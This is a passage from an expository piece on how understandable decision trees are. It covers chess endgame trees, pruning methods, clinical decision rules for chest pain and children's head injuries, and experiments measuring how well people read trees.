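According to Gaines, the finished solution consists of nine trees with 122 nodes in all. They use 36 attributes, with no more than seven in any one tree. The top tree has only five questions. White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise, White doesn't win if a black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen, if White is in stalemate, or if Black has either of two kinds of delaying threat. In all other positions White wins. The two kinds of threat are sub-problems with trees of their own, but a chess player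 can follow the argument without reading those trees.

Shapiro and two others made the first version, and he describes all three as far from expert at the full game. They chose the sub-problems and attributes and corrected them until they could find no more mistakes. Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then supplied 263 examples meant to make the rules fail, and exposed 23 faults. The group obtained a full table for the ending only after this. It showed that the trees, by then trained on 325 examples from the experts, were wrong in 15 positions, or about one in 14,000.

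Kopec showed almost no deference, in large part because Shapiro wanted him to find failures and the program could use each counterexample to grow a better tree.

In chess, the builders could also tell when their attributes were inadequate. If two positions have the same value for every attribute but one is won and the other drawn, an attribute must be missing or wrong, unless someone has mislabelled an example. Shapiro calls this a clash. In a simpler trial, king and pawn against king, it took eight attempts to remove the clashes from the sub-problem for pawns on the edge of the board, and its list of attributes grew from four to ten. A clash is a less clear signal in medicine, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes by chance.

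Shapiro concluded that structured induction produces rules people can understand. Part of his evidence was a feature that printed each test the program had applied to a position, with its outcome. This feature cut the time for fixing the 15 errors to two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long. He also showed Kopec three versions of the printout for one position. Kopec preferred the shortest, which left out every test that hadn't affected the result and so gave him the least to check. He thought it promised to be fully adequate for an expert user. Shapiro notes that this version is no use for finding errors, because it leaves those tests out.

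Kopec had also helped to build the rules, so he is a poor stand-in for an outsider. Gaines, who came to them later, judged even the nine small trees fairly difficult to understand, and incomprehensible once combined into one. That is one researcher's opinion, and he was promoting an alternative, a diagram that states a general rule and then its exceptions. His program produced such a diagram for the pawn ending directly from the data, without Shapiro's sub-problems, and he considers it about as simple as the structured solution. But the data still described each position by the 36 attributes that Shapiro's experts had devised, so people had already done much of the work.

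Others used the method outside chess. Michie describes EARL, a system that an insurance company used to diagnose faults in large electrical transformers. It agreed with the expert it was based on in all 30 test cases. This shows that the builders had copied the expert faithfully, but the expert could still have been wrong.

### Pruning and rewriting the tree

Quinlan looked for remedies that did not require an expert. *Simplifying Decision Trees* compares four methods, meant to simplify trees without making them less accurate, on trees from several domains. The methods are cost-complexity pruning, which CART uses; reduced-error pruning; pessimistic pruning, which raises the error rate measured on the training data because that rate is usually too low; and conversion to rules.

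Reduced-error pruning needs records that the program didn't use to grow the tree. For each branch, the program counts the mistakes the tree makes on these records and the mistakes it would make with a single leaf in place of the branch. Suppose the hospital with the infection tree had set some records aside, including 20 for patients with low oxygen. If the age question leads to five mistakes among those 20, and a leaf that always predicts death also leads to five, the program replaces the question with the leaf. The program starts with the replacement that removes the most mistakes and repeats the process until any further replacement would add mistakes.

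The method does well on noisy data. Mingers (1989), in *An Empirical Comparison of Pruning Methods for Decision Tree Induction*, tested five pruning methods in several domains and found that three, including reduced-error pruning, performed well, while the other two could cause problems. But Mingers treats pruning as a way to make a tree statistically reliable, and making it understandable as a separate, later stage. The distinction matters greatly for Michie's complaint, because a correct endgame tree contains no noise, and any cut that changes one of its answers makes it wrong somewhere. Pruning that preserves accuracy can therefore do little to make the kind of tree that the master couldn't read easier to understand.

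Conversion to rules can help even there. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule, and the program drops the conditions that make no difference. In the small rook-and-knight tree, one path passes seven tests before it reaches "safe". Two of them are enough, because the knight's side is safe whenever the rook stands next to the black king and its own king is at distance 2. The other five are on the path only because they happen to come first in the tree. Gaines shows that C4.5, Quinlan's later program, turned the tree's 20 leaves into 15 rules this way. He adds that either version would be very tedious to explain in words, so the gain here was modest.

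### Giving up accuracy on purpose

Marko Bohanec and Ivan Bratko, two computer scientists in Ljubljana, dropped the demand for full accuracy. In *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees* (1994), they start with a tree that is completely correct but too complicated, and look for the smallest pruned version that is still accurate enough. People often explain things this way, giving a rough rule first and the exceptions later. Their program finds the most accurate pruned tree of each size without trying every pruned tree. It works out the best way to prune each branch to each possible size, then combines the results. They found that trees from real-world data could generally lose much more of their size than trees from artificial data for the same loss of accuracy.

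The 20-leaf tree that Gaines reproduces is small enough to prune by hand on this principle:

| Leaves | Wrong answers among the 647 cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 16 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 98.5% |
| 6 | 19 | 97.1% |
| 1 | 34 | 94.7% |

Halving the tree lowers accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. (Each case is a combination of attributes and may stand for many positions or few, so accuracy over all positions could differ.) High accuracy can hide missed losses, though. The one-leaf tree in the last row always answers "safe" and is right in 94.7% of cases, but it misses all 34 combinations in which the knight's side is lost. The six-leaf tree, at 97.1%, still misses 13 of them.

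Choosing the tree's size therefore also means choosing which mistakes to accept, and the program can't make that choice alone. In chess, an expert could look up the 13 missed cases in the table and decide whether they matter. But someone who sees only the six-leaf drawing can't tell that it misses any cases.

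## Emergency medicine: trees that doctors helped build, tested and sometimes ignored

Medicine has no table of correct answers like the one for chess endgames, so researchers have to test a tree by enrolling patients, recording its prediction for each one and finding out what happened to them. Two teams in North American emergency departments did this with thousands of patients. Both teams included doctors and grew their trees by recursive partitioning, the splitting procedure of CART. The tree for chest pain was about as good as doctors at identifying heart attacks, but it had little effect on practice. The trees for children with head injuries came into common use.

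### A tree for chest pain

Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain aren't having a heart attack (myocardial infarction), in which part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood. *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (Goldman, Weinberg and colleagues, 1982) described an early version of a decision tree for sorting these patients. According to the paper, doctors who were unsure faced pressure to admit the patient, for fear of missing someone at high risk.

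The team included the statistician Richard Olshen, later a co-author of CART. In *A Conversation with Richard A. Olshen* (Rice, 2015), Olshen said that the hard part of a classification problem is usually knowing which features to include, rather than choosing a method. He thought statisticians had to go humbly to the experts in a subject and learn from them.

*A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (Goldman, Cook and colleagues, 1988) describes a later version, built from the records of 1,379 patients at two hospitals. Medical Algorithms' *Protocol for Evaluating Patients with Chest Pain in the Emergency Department* sets it out question by question. The tree has 13 questions and 14 leaves, and no patient needs more than eight answers. The answers all come from the patient's history, a physical examination and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording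 of the heart's electrical activity.

The root splits patients by whether their ECG has certain new changes typical of a heart attack. Of the patients with those changes, 75% were having a heart attack. Suppose a 55-year-old woman doesn't have them, her pain began three hours ago, and she has never had heart trouble. The pain has spread to her left arm but not to her back, abdomen or legs. It isn't stabbing, and pressing on her chest doesn't bring it on. She ends at a leaf where 17% of patients had a heart attack. Because her risk is at least 7%, the protocol recommends sending her to the coronary care unit, where staff monitor the heart closely.

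A doctor can question parts of this tree. If the woman were 38, her path would end at the question about age with a prediction of no heart attack, and nobody would ask about a second kind of ECG change, which suggests the heart is short of blood. But if her pain had not spread to her arm, that question would have come up, and a yes would have sent her to coronary care. It seems odd that pain in the left arm, a familiar warning sign, should make part of the ECG irrelevant. Marshall raises the same objection to a tree for asthma, where frequent urgent visits count only for patients who haven't recently been in hospital. Those visits may matter just as much for the others, and Marshall sees no way to test whether a difference like this between branches is real.

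One leaf is also labeled "no heart attack" although its rate is 8%, just above the cut-off. The label and the rate may no longer match because the printed rates include patients from the later test. Readers can spot the mismatch only because the version by Medical Algorithms gives both.

### As accurate as the doctors

Goldman and colleagues then tested the tree on 4,770 new patients at six hospitals, four of them community hospitals. They compared its recommendations with what doctors had decided without it. Sensitivity, the share of heart attacks identified, was 88.0% for the tree and 87.8% for the doctors. Specificity, the share of other patients kept out of coronary care, was 74% for the tree and 71% for the doctors.

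When the tree predicted a heart attack it was right 32% of the time, which implies that about 12% of all the patients were having one. Among 1,000 such patients, the tree and the doctors would each miss about 15 of roughly 120 heart attacks. The doctors would also send about 255 people without heart attacks to coronary care, compared with about 230 for the tree. The tree was therefore no safer than the doctors, but it would save the cost of coronary care for about 25 people who didn't need it.

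The 32% also depends on how many of the patients are having heart attacks. In a study group where half the patients had heart attacks, a tree with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right 77% of the time when it predicted one. Olshen gave Rice a similar example of a classifier trained on 500 women with breast cancer and 500 without it, then used at a county fair where perhaps one woman in 500 has the disease.

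Goldman's team cautioned that the protocol shouldn't override careful judgement in individual cases, and that only further study could determine whether doctors who used it would do better.

### What doctors did with the estimates

Thomas Lee, who had helped build the 1988 tree, led a trial to find out. The trial (Lee, Pearson and Johnson, 1995) included 1,921 patients with acute chest pain at a teaching hospital. Doctors received risk estimates and recommendations on flowsheets and stickers for five weeks, then worked without them for five weeks, with a two-week break after the first period and another break after the second. The team ran this cycle six times.

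The estimates had no clear effect on care. The hospital admitted 52% of patients when doctors had the estimates and 51% when they didn't, and 10% went to coronary care in both periods. The average stay was 4.9 days either way, and average costs were $7,822 and $7,955, a small difference given how widely costs varied. Even patients at low risk, for whom the advice should have made the most difference, received the same care.

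The doctors didn't defer to the estimates, but they may not have scrutinized them either. The trial measured their decisions, which doesn't show whether they studied the estimates and disagreed or never looked at the stickers. The tool may also have had little effect because there were few admissions to cut. The 1988 figures imply that doctors were then sending about 36% of patients to coronary care, compared with 10% at Lee's hospital, though the comparison is rough because the hospitals and patients differed.

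Lee and Goldman (2000), in *Evaluation of the Patient with Acute Chest Pain*, gave three possible reasons why doctors often don't use such aids: they are too busy, they are unsure of the aid's value, or they worry about the legal and clinical consequences of sending home someone who is having a heart attack. The last worry was reasonable, since about 25% of the patients sent home by mistake died within a short time, at least twice the rate expected if they had been admitted. Such cases were also the largest source of malpractice losses in emergency departments. An unnecessary admission cost $2,000 to $5,000 at many institutions, but the doctor didn't pay for it.

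A little algebra shows why a doctor could believe every number in the tree and still reject its advice. Suppose a missed heart attack is *c* times as bad as a needless admission, and the patient's risk is *p*. Admission is the better choice when *pc* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

A cut-off of 7% therefore treats a missed heart attack as about 13 times as bad as a needless admission. A doctor who thinks it is 100 times as bad should admit anyone whose risk is above 1%, and hardly any leaf of the tree has a risk that low. Relias Media's *The Missed MI* cites from memory a 4% chance of acute heart trouble even when all the answers were negative, and asks whether a doctor could really send such a patient home. It admits that this is a little unfair to Goldman's algorithm, and the tree's own leaf for patients with no warning signs has a rate of 2%, which is still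 one patient in 50.

The tree was also designed to detect only heart attacks, while doctors had to consider unstable angina too, in which the heart is short of blood and a heart attack may follow. Lee and Goldman estimate that 30 to 35% of emergency patients with acute chest pain have unstable angina, about twice as many as have heart attacks. So a doctor could have good reason to admit a patient whom the tree correctly classified as not having a heart attack.

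### From an accurate rule to a useful one

Medicine has a standard way of keeping accuracy and usefulness apart. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2019) grades a clinical decision rule by the tests it has been through:

| Level | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| IV | Built the rule and checked it only by statistical methods on the original data |
| III | Tested it prospectively on new patients from a single population |
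| II | Tested it prospectively in several populations other than the original one |
| I | Shown that using the rule changes what doctors do or how patients fare |

According to the form, a rule at Level IV isn't ready for use on patients. A tree that has only been through CART's cross-validation would be at that level. Goldman's protocol had passed a large test at six hospitals, but it failed at Level I in Lee's trial.

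In 1997, a US expert group rated the protocol's accuracy for heart attacks as excellent but didn't recommend it for routine use, because the only trial of its benefits had found no effect (Lau, Ioannidis and Balk, 2001, *Evaluation of Technologies for Identifying Acute Cardiac Ischemia in Emergency Departments*).

The same report is much more favorable to a rival aid called ACI-TIPI. This equation uses symptoms and ECG readings to calculate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a patient has unstable angina or a heart attack. The ECG machine prints the result at the top of the recording. Lau and colleagues conclude that in large controlled trials it reduced unnecessary admissions without reducing necessary ones. Doctors can follow a tree far more easily than an equation, so if this is right, readability mattered less than covering the right conditions and giving doctors a result without any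 effort on their part. But the evidence is disputed, and Lee and Goldman cite work on the same aid among the trials in which algorithms had little effect on doctors without training.

A decision aid may help doctors mainly through the training they receive in it. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* describes a hospital where doctors heard about an aid at a departmental conference, at least six months before a planned trial of it. The odds of admission to coronary care fell to about a sixth of what they had been. The residents (doctors still in training) became as accurate as the aid at its best, whether or not they used it. They had apparently learned which facts to concentrate on and no longer needed the tool. A readable rule is well suited to teaching doctors in this way, but a trial that counts only how often they consult the rule would not measure this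 benefit.

The best result for one of Goldman's rules came from a hospital that made it official policy. This later, simpler rule uses the ECG and three risk factors (low blood pressure, signs of fluid in the lungs, and unstable heart disease) to sort patients into four groups by their risk of a major complication within 72 hours. *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage* (Reilly et al., 2002) studied a large public hospital that adopted an adapted version as its standard of care after three months of pilot testing and training. The study compared 207 patients from before the change with 1,008 from after it.

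After the change, doctors sent 36% of the patients who had no major complication to an observation unit or an ordinary ward, up from 21%. All of the improvement came from patients at very low risk. The share of patients with complications who went to a cardiac bed rose from 89% to 94%, but so few patients had complications that the study couldn't rule out a drop of 11 percentage points. It also had no control group during the same months, so something else at the hospital could have contributed. Still, the results contrast strikingly with those of Lee's stickers, and 16 of the 19 doctors surveyed thought the rule had improved care.

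Even careful readers can make mistakes. The completed copy of the *Critical Review Form* for this trial swaps the two main figures, giving 21% with the rule and 36% without it, though its conclusion is correct.

### Head injuries in children

A CT scan will show whether a child who has hit their head has a dangerous injury inside the skull. But the scan's radiation slightly raises the child's risk of cancer, and few such children have a serious injury. In *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009) developed a rule to identify children who could safely go without a scan. It is usually called the PECARN rule, after the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network, through which they worked.

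The team enrolled 42,412 children at 25 emergency departments, all of them fully alert or nearly so. It used 33,785 to build the rule and kept 8,627 for testing. An injury counted as clinically important if the child died of it, needed brain surgery, spent more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or stayed in hospital for at least two nights because of it. Only 376 children, or 0.9%, had such an injury.

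The researchers grew one tree for children under two and another for older children. A baby can't report a headache, for example, so the tree for the younger group has a question about whether the parents think the child is acting normally. The other questions for this group are about the child's mental state, loss of consciousness for five seconds or more, a severe cause of injury such as a long fall, a skull fracture the doctor can feel, and swelling of the scalp anywhere but the forehead. The questions for older children are about mental state, any loss of consciousness, vomiting, a severe cause of injury, signs of a fracture at the base of the skull, and severe headache. A child with none of the six signs for their age is at very low risk.

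With injuries this rare, a tree that predicted "no injury" for everyone would be right 99.1% of the time, like the one-leaf chess tree that always predicted "safe". Kuppermann's team therefore set the program to weight a missed injury far more heavily than a needless scan. If one missed injury counted as much as 500 needless scans, the formula for chest pain would label a leaf low risk only if fewer than one in 501 children in it had an injury, or about 0.2%. If the two errors counted equally, the limit would be 50%.

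This caution produces many false alarms. The *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* list the results for the children set aside for testing. Among those under two, the rule caught all 25 important injuries and correctly cleared 53.7% of the children without one. Among the older children, it caught 61 of 63 and cleared 58.2% of the rest. Because the younger group had only 25 injuries, the rule's true sensitivity for that group could be as low as 86%. The test patients came from the same network of hospitals as the children used to build the rule, and the guidelines class this as internal validation.

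Jones and Patrick, in *When is it safe to forego a CT in kids*, advised family doctors to use the rule without waiting for more evidence. They gave this advice the top grade, A, which is for consistent evidence of good quality, but cited only the 2009 study. That study was good evidence, but a single study can't show that findings are consistent.

Tests elsewhere came later, and the early ones were small. The Italian guidelines list two from 2014, one of 2,428 children at a hospital in the United States and another in Italy, and one of 1,009 children at a single American hospital. The rule missed no important injuries in either study, but there were only 19 in the first and 21 in the second. Lorton, Poullaouec and colleagues (2016) evidently wanted stronger evidence. They wrote in *Validation of the PECARN clinical decision rule for children* that nobody had yet validated the rule prospectively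 in an independent population, and they ran such a study in France. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) rule in children*, studied 448 children in Korea. At the rate found in 2009, a group of that size would include about four important injuries, too few to say much about how often the rule misses one.

Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024) later reported a far larger test in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*. The test's published plan, *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, called for enough patients at six children's emergency departments in California and Texas to estimate sensitivity very precisely. Among older children, the rule caught 168 of 170 important injuries. According to Medical Xpress (2024), neither of the two missed children needed surgery or any treatment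 beyond observation in hospital. This is strong evidence, though Holmes and Kuppermann helped both to build the rule and to test it.

Even a result this clear is easy to misread. In a summary, NICHD, the US government's institute for child health, reports that among 14,352 older children the rule identified 168 of the 170 with significant injuries and 6,015 of the 6,017 without. But 14,182 of the children had no such injuries. The 6,017 are the children the rule placed at very low risk, two of whom were injured. The rule therefore cleared about 42% of the uninjured children, but anyone relying on the summary would think it cleared nearly all of them.

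Doctors probably accepted the rule more readily than Goldman's tree because following it means accepting much less risk. In the 2024 test, about one in 3,000 older children classed as "very low risk" had an important injury, whereas heart attack rates were 1 to 8% in the leaves of the chest-pain tree that kept patients out of coronary care. Doctors still scan some children whom the rule classes as very low risk, and one stated aim of the 2024 study was to find out why.

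### What a reader could have known from the trees

The builders made several checks before anyone used the trees on patients. Doctors helped choose the candidate questions. In the PECARN study, a second doctor independently examined some of the children so that the team could leave out signs on which doctors often disagreed. If two doctors feel the same child's scalp and only one finds a fracture, the prediction depends on which doctor examines the child. Both teams tested their finished rules on patients enrolled for the purpose, rather than on cases taken from old records.

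A reader could have guessed at only the first of these checks from the drawings of the trees. The questions are ones that a doctor would ask, which suggests that doctors helped choose them. Some omissions are also easy to see. Any emergency doctor today would notice that the chest-pain tree has no question about blood tests for heart damage, which weren't readily available when Goldman's team built it. But a reader couldn't tell from the drawings whether a second doctor had ever felt for the "skull fracture that the doctor can feel", whether there had been 8,627 test patients or none, or what the builders had counted as an important injury.

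Doctors who want to know these things have to read the studies, and some do. Calgary EM's *PECARN Minor Head Injury and Blunt Abdominal Injury Rule* (2025) appraises the 2024 study and also covers a companion rule for abdominal injuries. It notes the absence of laboratory tests and bedside ultrasound, questions whether they matter when sensitivity is already so high, and concludes that the results apply to the department's own patients. Most doctors will never read the studies themselves and will rely on colleagues who have. That is still trust, but it rests on tests that others can examine, and a tree's appearance can't replace those tests. Other hospitals disputed a tree for predicting death from COVID-19 that was even easier to read than these.

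## Experiments on how well people read trees

The chess master who could not understand Quinlan's tree at all was only one reader of one tree. To find out how well people read trees in general, researchers have to give many people the same trees and questions and mark their answers. Trees had been known for their readability since the 1980s, but *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) describes a 2011 study as probably the first to test how comprehensible people find such models.

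Allahyari and Lavesson showed 50 students pairs of models and asked which was easier to understand. The students found trees more comprehensible than lists of rules. But they were only giving opinions, and people can find a model clear and still misread it. Most later experiments therefore also measured how accurately and quickly people could use and explain a model.

### Trees against tables and rules

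*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Johan Huysmans and four colleagues, compared trees with rules and decision tables. A decision table lists combinations of answers with the prediction for each. In the kind that did best, every case matches exactly one entry. The infection tree would become a table with three entries: normal oxygen, survives; low oxygen and 70 or younger, survives; low oxygen and older than 70, dies.

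Huysmans's team asked participants to classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The team recorded how often participants were right, how long they took and how confident they felt. Results were better with the tables than with the trees or the rules.

All the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, and the models had only two possible outcomes. The students were presumably used to reading other kinds of tables, which may have helped. Still, the result is some evidence against the common view that trees and rules are the easiest models to understand. A tree contains the same information as its table, so drawing it as a tree apparently gave these beginners no advantage.

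### A survey about animals

*What makes classification trees comprehensible*, by Rok Piltaver and three colleagues, reports the most detailed experiment. They wrote 98 questions and recruited 69 people from a research institute in Slovenia and a university in Croatia. Of these, 52 answered every question: 26 computing students, 19 people with doctorates in data mining, and 7 other IT specialists with little or no experience of trees. The other 17 did only the first task.

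All the trees sorted animals into seven classes, including mammals, birds and reptiles, using questions such as whether the animal gives milk or has fins. The team chose this subject because everybody knows it, so that mistakes would come from difficulty reading the tree rather than from gaps in zoological knowledge. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, 2 to 4 branches at each question, and depths of 2 to 7.

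In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues describe an earlier version of the survey and how they made the trees. A program grew the basic tree, which had seven leaves. Cutting it down to three or four leaves gave unnatural trees, so they grew new small ones from fewer attributes, chosen so that each leaf held similar animals. Respondents had to answer a practice question correctly before each task, which kept people who had misunderstood the instructions from distorting the results.

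Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | What the reader had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal from a list of ten attributes | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Say which attributes would have to change for, say, a fish to count as an amphibian | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Decide whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class of animals | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
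| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as not flying for a bird | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Nearly everyone could do the first task, which is what people usually mean when they say that anyone can follow a tree. The last task is closer to what the geologists in Istanbul wanted from their landslide tree, which was to learn something about landslides. Each node showed how many animals of the class had reached it, and the reader had to find the question that separated a few birds from the rest. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, even though the largest tree for this task had only 11 leaves.

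Experience with trees made a large difference in two of the tasks. The data mining experts got 89% right in the discover task and the students 64%, while in the explain task the experts got 96% right and the students 83%. The two groups did equally well in the validate task. The students had all taken at least an introductory course in data mining, so someone who had never seen a tree might well have done worse.

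### Why the depth of the answer mattered most

Piltaver's team paid particular attention to question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer a question. In the infection tree, the question depth is one for a patient with normal oxygen and two for the 64-year-old woman, so her case takes more work even though the tree is the same.

In the classify task, the team made 18 comparisons between questions that differed by one step in question depth but came from trees with similar numbers of leaves and branches. People took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 of the comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16. No other property of the trees had such a consistent effect.

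For each extra question, the reader has to find another value in the list and pick another branch. Branches off the animal's path add almost no work, so a large tree can be quick to use if the answer is near the root.

The number of leaves did matter when a question wasn't trivial. It came closer to question depth in importance in the validate and discover tasks, because the reader has to look through more of the tree. It mattered most when the team asked people to rate how hard whole trees were to comprehend, on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very difficult". Across the 11 trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.57 with the depth of the whole tree.

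Question depth therefore matters most to a doctor using the tree for one patient, while the number of leaves matters most to whoever decides whether the hospital should use it.

The evidence on depth is mainly about time and effort. In the classify task, people made hardly any mistakes, and deeper questions didn't produce more. In the other tasks, accuracy fell with depth, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers warn against extending their results to large trees, and none of the trees they tested had an average rating as hard as "difficult to comprehend".

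### How much the drawing matters

The respondents also compared pairs of trees side by side. The team converted their answers to a scale from 0 (equally comprehensible) to 3 (one much more comprehensible than the other). Respondents found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10, by an average of 1.92. They found an ordinary drawing of a tree more comprehensible than the same tree set out as plain text, by 2.31, so presentation made more difference than six extra leaves did.

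Replacing the names of the attributes and classes with meaningless ones lowered a tree's score by 1.54 points. Placing the shorter branches on the left and the longer ones on the right raised the score slightly, by 0.56 points. Almost half of the respondents thought the layout made no difference, while 42% preferred the ordered layout and under 10% preferred the random one.

People disagreed about how many branches a question should have. When the team showed them a tree with two branches at each question beside a version with three, most clearly preferred one, but those who did were split about evenly between the two. For two trees with nine leaves each, one twice as deep as the other, the average difference was just 0.15.

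These opinions may partly reflect habit, because the respondents had spent half an hour or more with one style of drawing before comparing it with others. The timed tasks gave firmer evidence that checking a negative statement took longer and led to more mistakes than checking a positive one. This wording had a larger effect than the tree's depth, leaves or branches. A badly worded description could therefore make the same tree harder to use.

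### Two measures of difficulty

Programs that grow trees need a number for comprehensibility if they are to take it into account, and most simply count leaves. Piltaver's team proposed two alternatives. The first adds up the depths of the leaves:

*c*₁ = Σ *w* × *d*,

where *d* is the depth of a leaf, *w* is a weight that the user can choose, and Σ means the sum over all the leaves. The second also takes account of how many branches the reader has to choose from:

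*c*₂ = Σ *w* × *B*,

where *B* is the total number of branches at all the questions on the way to the leaf.

The infection tree has one leaf at depth 1 and two at depth 2. If every weight is 1, *c*₁ is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Each question has two branches, so *B* is 2 for the first leaf and 4 for each of the others, and *c*₂ is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. In any tree with only two-way questions, *c*₂ is twice *c*₁, so the two measures put such trees in the same order.

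The two measures differ when questions have more than two answers. Suppose a single three-way question sorted the patients into those with normal oxygen, those aged 70 or younger with low oxygen, and those older than 70 with low oxygen. Then *c*₁ would drop from 5 to 3, as if the tree had become much easier, while *c*₂ would only drop from 10 to 9. The second measure seems more realistic, because the reader still has to consider the same facts. It also correlated better with people's ratings (0.90 compared with 0.74).

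The weights can reflect how many cases end at each leaf. Of the 100 infection patients, 50 leave at the first question and 50 go on to the second, so the weighted *c*₂ is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If only 10 patients left at the first question, it would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. A tree therefore gets a better score if it deals with common cases early. Weighting by cases raised the correlation to 0.94.

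Even so, neither measure did better than counting leaves, at 0.97. With only 11 trees, the differences are too small to show that leaf counts are better. The case for the new measures rests more on the weights, which let a hospital prioritize the leaves that matter to it, than on their performance in the survey.

### Larger trees and familiar words

In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) tested trees with up to 30 questions, on topics closer to real use. Each tree imitated a neural network that either decided on loans or diagnosed heart disease. The 63 participants were friends and acquaintances of the team, 28 of whom had doctorates. They used the trees to classify cases and to judge whether statements were true, such as the statement that a man's education affects his chance of getting a loan.

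People were slower and less accurate with more complex trees, and rated them harder to understand. The team's main interest, however, was in the choice of questions. They gave the program an ontology, a formal scheme that arranges concepts from general to specific, and made it prefer questions about general ones. To do this, the program multiplies the usual score of a question by

log *s* / log *t*,

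where *s* is the number of concepts in the scheme that fall under the question's concept and *t* is the number in the whole scheme. In their small example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" is so specific that it would keep only 27% of its score.

People classified 94% of cases correctly with trees grown using the ontology, compared with 87% with trees grown without it, and took 24 seconds on average instead of 43. They also judged 90% of statements correctly instead of 78%. The trees grown with the ontology imitated the networks slightly less well, by about one percentage point at most.

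The new trees also contained different questions and were slightly simpler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. Specialists might gain less, because terms that are obscure to the team's friends may be familiar to a cardiologist. The method gives a score of zero to any question about something missing from the ontology, so whoever writes the ontology also decides which questions the tree can include, and a reader wouldn't notice this restriction.

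### Readers without training

Even a very small tree is too complex for some people. For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 members of the public in the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, who had no technical knowledge of AI. The researchers showed them cards with twelve ways of presenting an AI system's prediction, such as bar charts, similar examples and trees. The predictions concerned house prices, diabetes risk, self-driving cars and bird identification.

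One card showed a tree with two features and two layers of questions, about the size of the infection tree. Some participants struggled with it. One called it "confusing" and another thought it had "too much information". Others liked it, and one considered it the most logical of the cards. Several wanted the system to mark their own path through the tree, because they cared about the price of their own house rather than how the model priced houses in general.

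The interviews show that some people had difficulty understanding the tree, but Jin and colleagues don't say how many. The three complaints they quote about this all come from the bird task, where people had a picture to look at and may not have seen the point of a diagram. The content on the cards was also invented, and nobody had to work out a prediction and have it checked.

Easier formats also had problems. Everyone understood a chart that showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction, but some participants thought it showed causes. One planned to change their diet rather than go to the gym because body weight had a longer bar than exercise.

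Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, marked people's answers. They trained decision trees to predict heart disease and turned them into sentences. Some explanations gave only the path for one patient, and others gave every rule in the tree that led to high risk. The 49 readers were recruited online as stand-ins for heart patients, and four-fifths of them were aged 30 or under.

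After each explanation, participants ticked the features they thought had influenced the model. The team scored the participants' mistakes from 0 (none) to 1. Participants also rated, from 0 to 1, how well they understood what the model would do with another patient.

| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Mistakes | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, easier | 6 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
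| One path, harder | 9 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| All high-risk rules, easier | 6 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| All high-risk rules, harder | 10 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

People made four times as many mistakes with the last explanation as with the first, yet felt they understood it at least as well. The differences in mistakes between the easier and harder versions were statistically significant, but the differences in self-rated understanding were not. A patient or doctor who says a tree is clear may therefore be quite wrong about what it does.

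The wording arguably caused some of the mistakes. The harder explanations said, for instance, that a patient was at high risk "even if" some other feature was normal. The team counted that feature as relevant because the tree tested it. Around half or more of the participants left such features out, which is a natural reading of "even if". Others confused the different cholesterol measurements.

People's feelings were a better guide when the trees were drawn. Respondents in the animal survey gave worse ratings to trees with more leaves, and respondents in the study by Confalonieri and colleagues gave worse ratings to more complex trees. This may be because anyone can see that a drawing is large, whereas size is harder to notice in a list of fluent sentences, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

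### The question at the top

The drawing of a tree can itself mislead readers. In the study by Bell and colleagues (2022), for example, some people mistook the root for the most important feature. This is understandable, since the root is at the top, every path starts there, and on most pages the most important thing comes first.

Even in a tree with two questions, the one at the root may not be the most important. The infection tree asks about oxygen first, but it predicts that the 64-year-old woman survives whatever her oxygen level. If her oxygen is normal, the tree predicts survival at the first question, and if it is low, the tree predicts survival at the second because of her age. For her, the age question is the one that matters. The program put oxygen at the root because it was the best single question for dividing all 100 patients, which doesn't make it the most important to the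 final predictions.

Specialists sometimes encourage beginners to read trees this way. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, state as a general fact that features near the root are more important than those near the leaves. This is often a reasonable rule of thumb, because more cases pass through the upper questions, but it can be wrong for a particular tree.

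Piltaver's team recommend putting the most important information, and whatever applies to the most common cases, near the top of the tree. That would make the natural reading correct more often, but ordinary tree programs don't check whether their trees follow this recommendation.

### When a tree is too small

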